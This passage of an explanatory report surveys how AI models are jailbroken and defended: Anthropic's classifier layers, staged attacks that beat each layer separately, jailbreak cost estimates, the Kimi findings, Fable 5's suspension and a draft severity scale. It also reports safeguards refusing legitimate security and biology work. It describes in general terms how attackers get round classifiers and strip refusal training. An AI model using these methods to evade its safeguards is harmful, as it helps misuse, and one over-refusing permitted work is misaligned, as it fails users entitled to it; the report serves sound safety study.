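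They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports covered all ten questions, but nine reports covered more than six. When the researchers required the same level of detail as an unrestricted model, no report covered more than five.

Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer's contribution on a random tenth of the programme's prompts. The success rate was about 16% on a model without safety training and 14% on the ordinary safety-trained model. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers, which probably explains why the first two rates are low. The most successful reports had mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless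 or by producing very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it useless as a product. The researchers therefore built a second system from a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted content and new rules about chemical weapons. Automated attacks unlike those in the system's training data succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 more refusals, so the true increase is somewhat uncertain.

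These results come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the paper reports only automated tests of the version with an acceptable refusal rate. In a later summary, Anthropic mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug-bounty programme, although the programme described in the paper had found none.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the first generation of classifiers. One scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. The other has the model answer in code words or riddles. Both can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack that combined the techniques and 49% under another. The gap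 between those two scores suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

The researchers first replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It would receive both the list of flowers and the tulip. This increased the compute needed by half, so they put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it to screen all traffic. The screening classifier can raise many false alarms because it passes suspicious exchanges on to the exchange classifier instead of refusing them.

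In the final version, a probe does the first screening. By the researchers' estimate, a probe on a large model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. A single odd token could set off such a probe, so they trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}$$

where a positive $z$ points towards harm. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, and the probe raises no alarm. Training also gives most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. Otherwise the probe would learn to treat the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as suspicious, because each training label covers the whole exchange.

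The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of their two scores decides the outcome:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In tests on about 7,000 stored red-teaming exchanges, combining the probe with the classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe's failures were therefore closer to independent of the classifier's, and a second layer helps most when its failures are independent of the first's.

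The table compares the four systems that people attacked. A high-risk vulnerability is a technique that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
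| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is large, and Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1% for Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain because the tests found so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different Claude models, questions and rewards.

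The final system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than that of the separate classifiers in the table but slightly higher than those of both intermediate systems. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from 0.38%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, which used a different sample and different rules.

Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Bug-bounty participants also found none for the two-classifier cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that produces no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

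### Attacking the layers one at a time

A layered system is harder to break if the attacker has to beat every layer at once. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can sometimes attack the layers separately. The researchers built a system from open-weight models, with an input classifier, a main model and an output classifier. They set it to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate that favoured the defence but would be far too high for a real product. A persuasion attack that worked well on the unprotected model never got a harmful answer out of the strongest version of this system.

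In the staged attack, the researchers found a separate input to defeat each component, then combined these inputs. The combined attack succeeded on 71% of a set of clearly harmful requests, counting only answers that received the highest harm score. The attacker had no access to the models' weights but could tell which component had blocked each attempt. This made the search easier, because the attacker could work on one part of the attack at a time.

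McKenzie and colleagues also developed an attack on a substitute system that they fully controlled, then used it on the target, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. This success rate slightly overstates what an outsider could achieve, because the researchers selected the most promising candidate attacks by testing them on the target's separate components.

The layers still helped, since the staged attack was less successful than the persuasion attack is on a model with no classifiers. The test system's output classifier also waited for the complete answer, while Anthropic's reads the answer as the model writes it. The researchers expect their transferred attack would fail against that kind of classifier. However, they found weaknesses in the layered systems around Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking individual components, so the general approach is not limited to small test systems.

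They recommend several countermeasures:

- Make all refusals look alike, whether a classifier or the model itself produced them.
- Run every layer even after an early one has flagged the request, so that response times reveal nothing.
- Don't publish the safeguard models or close relatives of them, or offer them as a separate service.
- Train the safeguard models on private data, so that they differ from any substitute an attacker can build.

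These measures have drawbacks. Running every layer uses computing power on requests that the provider has already decided to block. Making refusals look alike leaves honest users unsure what went wrong, and users object to hidden restrictions. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic did not show users when a safeguard was limiting their work developing advanced language models. Anthropic later apologised and made that safeguard visible, according to Fortune (2026).

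McKenzie and colleagues, in *STACK*, and Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, also disagree about what an output classifier should read. McKenzie's group gave theirs only the answer, because a prompt that fools the input classifier might also fool an output classifier that reads it. Cunningham's group included the prompt, because otherwise the model can answer in coded language. Both risks are real, but Anthropic's red-teaming results favour including the prompt. The attackers were mostly human, though, and an automated staged attack might find more to exploit.

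### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request for harmfulness and blocks those above some threshold. Every developer who sets that threshold has to choose between missing more harmful requests and blocking more harmless ones. In an invented example, 1,000 questions about computer security include ten harmful ones. A high threshold might block 20 harmless questions and miss three harmful ones, while a low threshold might block 300 harmless questions and catch all ten harmful ones.

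Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately chose a low threshold for the model's cybersecurity classifiers, so they block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this zone the "safety margin" and made it much larger than for earlier models because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. A blocked request goes to a weaker Claude model, and the user receives a notice.

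The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary. Such a jailbreak unlocks requests within the margin, which are very unlikely to be dangerous, while the most harmful requests stay blocked. Anthropic judged the Fable 5 jailbreaks known at the end of June to be of this minor kind, though it was assessing its own product. After a reported bypass led to the model's temporary suspension, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

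Much of the burden of these protections falls on professionals who defend computer systems. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who complained that the model rejected anything loosely related to security, "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

 

Anthropic's own policy confirms that it blocks a good deal of legitimate work, though press reports such as *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) can't show how often. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, do the same things as criminals. Anthropic expects to block this work, along with bug-bounty research, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. It also blocks a large fraction of requests that it considers low-risk.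 Blocking a penetration tester's request is therefore intended, but a programmer who can't get help with debugging has been blocked by mistake or because of the safety margin.

Luta Security, a security firm, argues that these restrictions make defenders move more slowly than attackers. The argument is strongest for tasks that attackers can already do with other tools, since blocking those tasks barely hinders them. It is weaker for tasks that only the most capable models can do, because a classifier that allows defenders' requests may also allow attackers' requests unless the provider knows who is asking. Anthropic therefore gives only selected partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, instead of loosening the classifier for everyone.

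A system with a low average refusal rate can still refuse many requests on particular subjects. For example, if it refuses 0.05% of all requests, and all of those refusals are among the 0.5% of requests that concern chemistry, it refuses one chemistry request in ten. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in refusals on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

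Developers can restrict fewer harmless requests by defining more precisely what their classifiers should allow. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

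Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1. Part of this drop comes from a policy change that allows the newer model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

### Why these layers do not bind a user of open weights

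Nearly all of these layers run on the provider's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately has no account for the provider to suspend and leaves no logs for it to review. The developer may publish classifiers alongside the model, but the user can choose not to run them. A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can add its own classifiers and account checks, but these apply only to its customers.

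Refusal training carries over when a model's weights are released, but users can remove it and then don't need a jailbreak prompt. According to the Frontier Model Forum, fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough. Arditi and colleagues achieved a similar effect without any training by removing the refusal direction.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data or training it to forget particular subjects. This is the only protection here that doesn't depend on controlling how people use the model. But much dangerous knowledge is also useful. For example, the biology needed to help with vaccines overlaps with the biology of modifying a pathogen. A model may also infer from related material some of what the filter removed. Users can put missing information back by including it in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on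 it, and may restore "forgotten" abilities with a small set of examples.

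## How hard are the leading models to jailbreak today?

A skilled attacker with enough time can probably still jailbreak any leading model, but the effort required varies enormously with the developer and the subject of the request. The longest series of tests comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute reports that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked, meaning an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to one model. It also reports that the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

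These jailbreaks have become harder to find, at least for some models. AISI tested two unnamed leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On the second, the expert needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the comparison measured only whether the models complied.

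In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at the institute does this work, says the same model took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. He calls expert time a rough measure because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know.

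### Measuring difficulty in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, tries to estimate how much a jailbreak costs. The researchers ran the same attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as fictional frames, personas, encodings and fixed follow-up messages. Most of these came from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

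The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half state a harmful aim openly, and the other half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

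Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per domain and dropped those that worked on fewer than four. They repeated the screening with 24 requests, then ran the remaining combinations on all 72. The first screen loses few good attacks, since a combination that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it.

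| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% and 46% were. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any model and had only picked building blocks that tend to work. The expert's combinations did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert mainly seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also yielded no universal jailbreaks.

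The average cost is the amount spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, the queries cost roughly $3,650 in total and yielded 63 universal jailbreaks. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be minor variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tests combinations one at a time, checks the promising ones on about 100 requests, and stops at the first that passes. Their estimate for this attacker corrects for near-duplicates.

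| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

The ranking of the models is more dependable than the dollar amounts. It stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, but the median cost over the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro if the attacker skips the quick screening and tests every combination in full. All the amounts include only the price of queries and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

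FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks at $24, compared with $206 in the table above, apparently because it divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, because its $58 figure is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

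### What can a search that finds nothing tell us?

Nobody can calculate an average cost from zero successes, but a failed search still sets a limit on how common successes can be. If a random combination is universal with probability $p$, then $n$ combinations all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

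The statistical rule of three lets us be 95% confident, after 1,000 failures, that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations are universal. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then have to test at least 334 combinations on average to find a universal one. If each test cost $10, success would cost at least about $3,300 on average. With FAR.AI's own costs, that minimum is about $14,200.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. The bound also depends on how long the researchers searched. Ten thousand failed attempts would have raised it about tenfold with the same model, so it doesn't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally robust. Nor does it show that $14,200 is enough to break either of them, because the pool may contain no universal jailbreak.

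Attacks outside the pool could also be much more effective. Timm and colleagues left out every method that revises its prompts in response to the target's replies, because running such a search thousands of times would have been too expensive. They note that these methods can work especially well on the most robust models. An automated attack that AISI's researchers published in February 2026 also beat the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's zeros are compatible with AISI's record of breaking every system, because AISI's experts could spend hours adapting to one target.

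The judge's errors make the zeros for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less reassuring. FAR.AI scored the answers with a language model and checked 600 of its verdicts against human labels. This judge wrongly accepted only 2.3% of failed attacks, but it missed 23.6% of real successes, including a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would typically score 67% and fall short of the bar. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten of the expert's combinations passed the bar for biology on the older Grok 4.3. But some attacks on the newer models may have worked without being counted.

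The judge probably doesn't explain the gap between the companies. FAR.AI's staff read 100 randomly chosen responses to attacks from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks. The staff were not weapons experts, though, and the study didn't test whether the harmful answers were correct.

### Newer models

The companies have released newer models since FAR.AI's test. xAI reports that on LatchBio's set of tasks, Grok 4.6 was better than any other model tested at refusing disguised biological hazards while still completing routine work, and was the only one to score above 50% on both measures. LatchBio found no mistaken refusals in its own analysis, and it attributes Grok's refusals to the model itself, whereas most of the other models relied on separate moderation. This is encouraging, but the test measures whether a model recognizes disguised hazards, which is easier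 than withstanding a search for jailbreaks. It also covers only biology, the one domain in which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

More recent figures come from Gray Swan, an AI safety company whose co-founder Zico Kolter helped invent GCG. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 54 models in its tests of chemical and biological misuse. The company attacks each model with single messages and longer conversations, and keeps the test items private so developers can't train on them. The table gives the chance that one attempt succeeds against each of the three newest models with published results.

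| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are for a single attempt. Even at a 2.9% success rate, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries, if the tries were independent and every request equally hard. The tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's summary of TechCrunch's coverage.

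Attackers also differ widely in skill, which an average success rate hides. In a competition that Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of these broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, but they averaged 133 successes each. The success rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

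Google's newest model did worse than OpenAI's on both kinds of misuse. In FAR.AI's earlier test, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on chemical misuse but not on biological misuse, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. We can't tell whether Google's safeguards have improved, because FAR.AI counted reusable techniques and Gray Swan measures how often single attempts succeed. Google had the best results in the tracker on prompt injection, where Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon followed 2.3% and 2.5% of hidden instructions within 15 attacks.

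### Do more capable models resist better?

Davies has seen little sign that smarter models understand what an attacker is doing and refuse, as some people expected when he started working on jailbreaks. His evidence includes a competition that AISI and Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, in which the public tried to make AI agents carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models.

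AISI compared each model's resistance to attacks from this competition with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models resisted slightly better, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$).

The $R^2$ of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. If AISI included all 22 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.65, so there could be anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The competition also tested agents with tools, and these may resist attacks differently than chatbots do.

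Comparisons within a single model are more persuasive, because its general capability is the same for every request. Davies's team took about 30 times as long to break one model's biological safeguards as to break its other safeguards. Similarly, between Grok 4.3 and 4.5, the number of the expert's combinations that were universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers for the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. If greater capability had caused the improvement, the other domains should have improved too.

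Davies and AISI conclude that a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends mainly on how much work its company puts into safeguards. The two companies with the best results in FAR.AI's test fit this view. Anthropic began using its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered safeguards with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Both had therefore been improving these systems for about a year before the test.

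The evidence for investment is indirect, since neither AISI nor FAR.AI reports what any company spent. Part of the difference between domains may also come from the subjects. AISI points out that some kinds of misuse have fewer harmless counterparts, so a company can block them without inconveniencing many users. The results do show that a company can't rely on greater capability alone to make a model safer. Greater capability can even help an attacker, for example if the main model understands an encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

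### Open-weight models and the Kimi findings

In AISI's tests, experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. For example, FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of the harmful requests in their study and the reference answers for scoring them. But keeping the weights private is not enough to protect a model. AISI found that experts broke poorly defended closed models about as fast as open ones, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both closed.

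The best-known recent case involves Kimi, a model family from Moonshot, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Mindgard, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, told the BBC that it had jailbroken Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 Swarm in July 2026. The finding drew headlines such as *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would discuss any topic and volunteer advice on other dangerous ones, according to *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian account of the BBC's report.

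Mindgard did not show that Kimi's advice would work in practice. It believes that, beyond getting dangerous advice, an attacker could use a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 to run code on Moonshot's computers and launch cyberattacks from there over the Internet. This risk would apply to the service that Moonshot runs, not to copies on users' own machines.

Mindgard says it emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later and published a blog post on 12 September that left out the key details of its method. It says Moonshot replied only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment. Moonshot told the BBC that it values outside contributions and was discussing the results with Mindgard. In an email to Mindgard, Moonshot said its model had generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests.

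A model can refuse nearly all direct requests for harmful help and still be jailbroken, as a later test of another Kimi model shows. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under a single reusable attack, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, and the attack worked in every domain they tested. The researchers work at FAR.AI and are independent of both Moonshot and Mindgard. Their result supports Mindgard's claim that Kimi's safeguards are weak, but it doesn't confirm what Mindgard found in the earlier models.

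Gray Swan's results also suggest that open-weight models are generally easier to manipulate. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded within 15 tries 94.3% of the time, though this figure is for prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. Kolter argues that such tests matter to businesses that run an open model on their own computers, because those businesses depend on the model's default protections.

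### Claims that someone has broken every model

Social media posts often make jailbreaking look easy, while company papers can make it look very hard. Davies thinks both impressions can come from accurate observations. A company may protect a model well against biological misuse but put little work into preventing offensive language. A user who gets the model to insult someone has found a real gap, but has shown nothing about the biological safeguards. A single harmful answer also doesn't show that the technique would work again, or on another request.

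Some jailbreakers claim to have broken every leading model, usually soon after its release. These claims may be true, but they are unverified until someone independent tries the technique on a set of requests and checks the answers. AISI makes a similar claim, but only about the systems it has tested. Its claim deserves more trust because AISI is independent of the companies and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to defend against the attacks it found, though outsiders can't check most of its results.

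Independent tests don't yet follow a common standard either. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them between models. The safeguards also change after a model's release. SecureBio, which tracks how models respond to risky biology questions, found in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that scores changed from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that companies keep adjusting the safeguards around their models. FAR.AI's July figures may therefore no longer be accurate for the same four models.

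## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

A success rate measures how easily an attacker can get past a model's safeguards, but not how much harm the attacker can then do. A jailbreak that rarely works can be more severe than one that always works, if the first produces a new way to break into a bank's computers and the second only produces insults. Developers and governments had no agreed scale for severity in June 2026, when a dispute over one jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks.

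### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the company received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. It couldn't check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm.

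The directive relied on export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls it the first use of these powers to restrict an AI model. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the talks had brought "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

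Anthropic confirms that this began when researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The dispute is about how much the finding mattered.

The government has said little publicly beyond citing national security and, CNAS reports, attributing the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic complained on 12 June that the letter contained no details and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to CNAS, officials had also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several companies besides Amazon, and they acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic's timeline mentions neither detail. If CNAS is right, the order was less abrupt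 than Anthropic's account suggests.

Anthropic's main defence is that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique behind them. Other models could be expected to find these vulnerabilities, since Anthropic had described them as simple and already known. A stricter test would apply the technique to flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its post doesn't describe such a test. The post also reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

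In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine considered the bypass trivial and the government's response disproportionate, though it admitted that it knew few specifics. It also accused Anthropic of trying to write the rules for its whole industry. CNAS was more concerned that the government had no standing procedure for reproducing and assessing a reported jailbreak before deciding what to do.

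### How far past the boundary does a jailbreak get?

Anthropic's case depends on whether Amazon's jailbreak got beyond the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Fable 5's filters deliberately block.

Suppose the bookshop's developer wants to keep the endings of all its detective novels secret, and also blocks questions about the suspects' alibis as a precaution. A prompt that gets the assistant to discuss an alibi is a minor jailbreak, because it reveals only material that was blocked as a precaution. A prompt that reveals the murderer in one particular novel is a narrow harmful jailbreak. If the same prompt works for every detective novel in the shop, it is a universal jailbreak.

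Anthropic classes Amazon's technique as minor and says it involved only routine defensive work. That description fits the vulnerability finding better than the exploit code. Anthropic's published policy for these filters lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", while the low-risk category largely overlaps with the safety margin. Defenders do write exploit demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real, but the policy still treats that kind of task as high-risk. The "minor" label is defensible because Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, could also write this exploit.

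People can also disagree about what counts as a "universal" jailbreak. CNAS reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic still wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. Presumably it didn't think the institute's technique worked on a wide enough range of tasks.

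### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

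| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain, or uplift | Existing tools already do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

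Capability gain is about expertise in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization is about skill with language models. A jailbreak could need clever prompting and still produce nothing that a security expert would find useful. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to sort working exploits from broken ones needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. The loss of accuracy that some jailbreaks cause would also lower it.

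If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which graders can raise but never lower. They can raise it, for instance, if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if the weakness will take a long time to fix, or if attackers can combine the jailbreak with others. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes several worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a textbook example of SQL injection, a common way of attacking website databases, rates CJS-0.

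Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0, based on Anthropic's evidence that other models could do everything in the report. But the scale wouldn't have settled the June dispute. An official who suspected that the technique could reach more dangerous vulnerabilities would have scored its capability gain higher, and the two sides would have argued about that score.

Adding the scores can also rank a jailbreak that offers slight help above one that produces expert-level exploits. Suppose jailbreak A produces such exploits for one target, but only one team can make it work, so it scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on every other axis. Jailbreak B offers slight help on many tasks and is fairly easy to find and use, so it scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other axes. B's total is 7 and A's is 4. Graders could use their discretion to raise A's score but not to lower B's.

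### Why the same output can lose its severity

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that many other programs include. Developers around the world rushed to fix it when it became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak as severe. A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find the same flaw would be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

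The draft has no formula for this, but the idea amounts to

$$U(t)=\max\big(0,\;A_{\text{jailbroken}}-A_{\text{elsewhere}}(t)\big)$$

where $U(t)$ is the uplift at time $t$, $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model, and $A_{\text{elsewhere}}(t)$ is what the best other available tools allow at that time. A developer can reduce $U$ by fixing the jailbreak. It also falls if a competitor releases a better model, even when nobody has fixed anything, so a rating is only meaningful with a date attached.

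Rating severity relative to the baseline, $A_{\text{elsewhere}}$, is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first. Blocking Fable 5 from finding Log4Shell today, for example, would inconvenience defenders and barely slow down an attacker who already has a scanner. But someone has to measure the baseline, and the rating depends on the result.

### Who sets the baseline?

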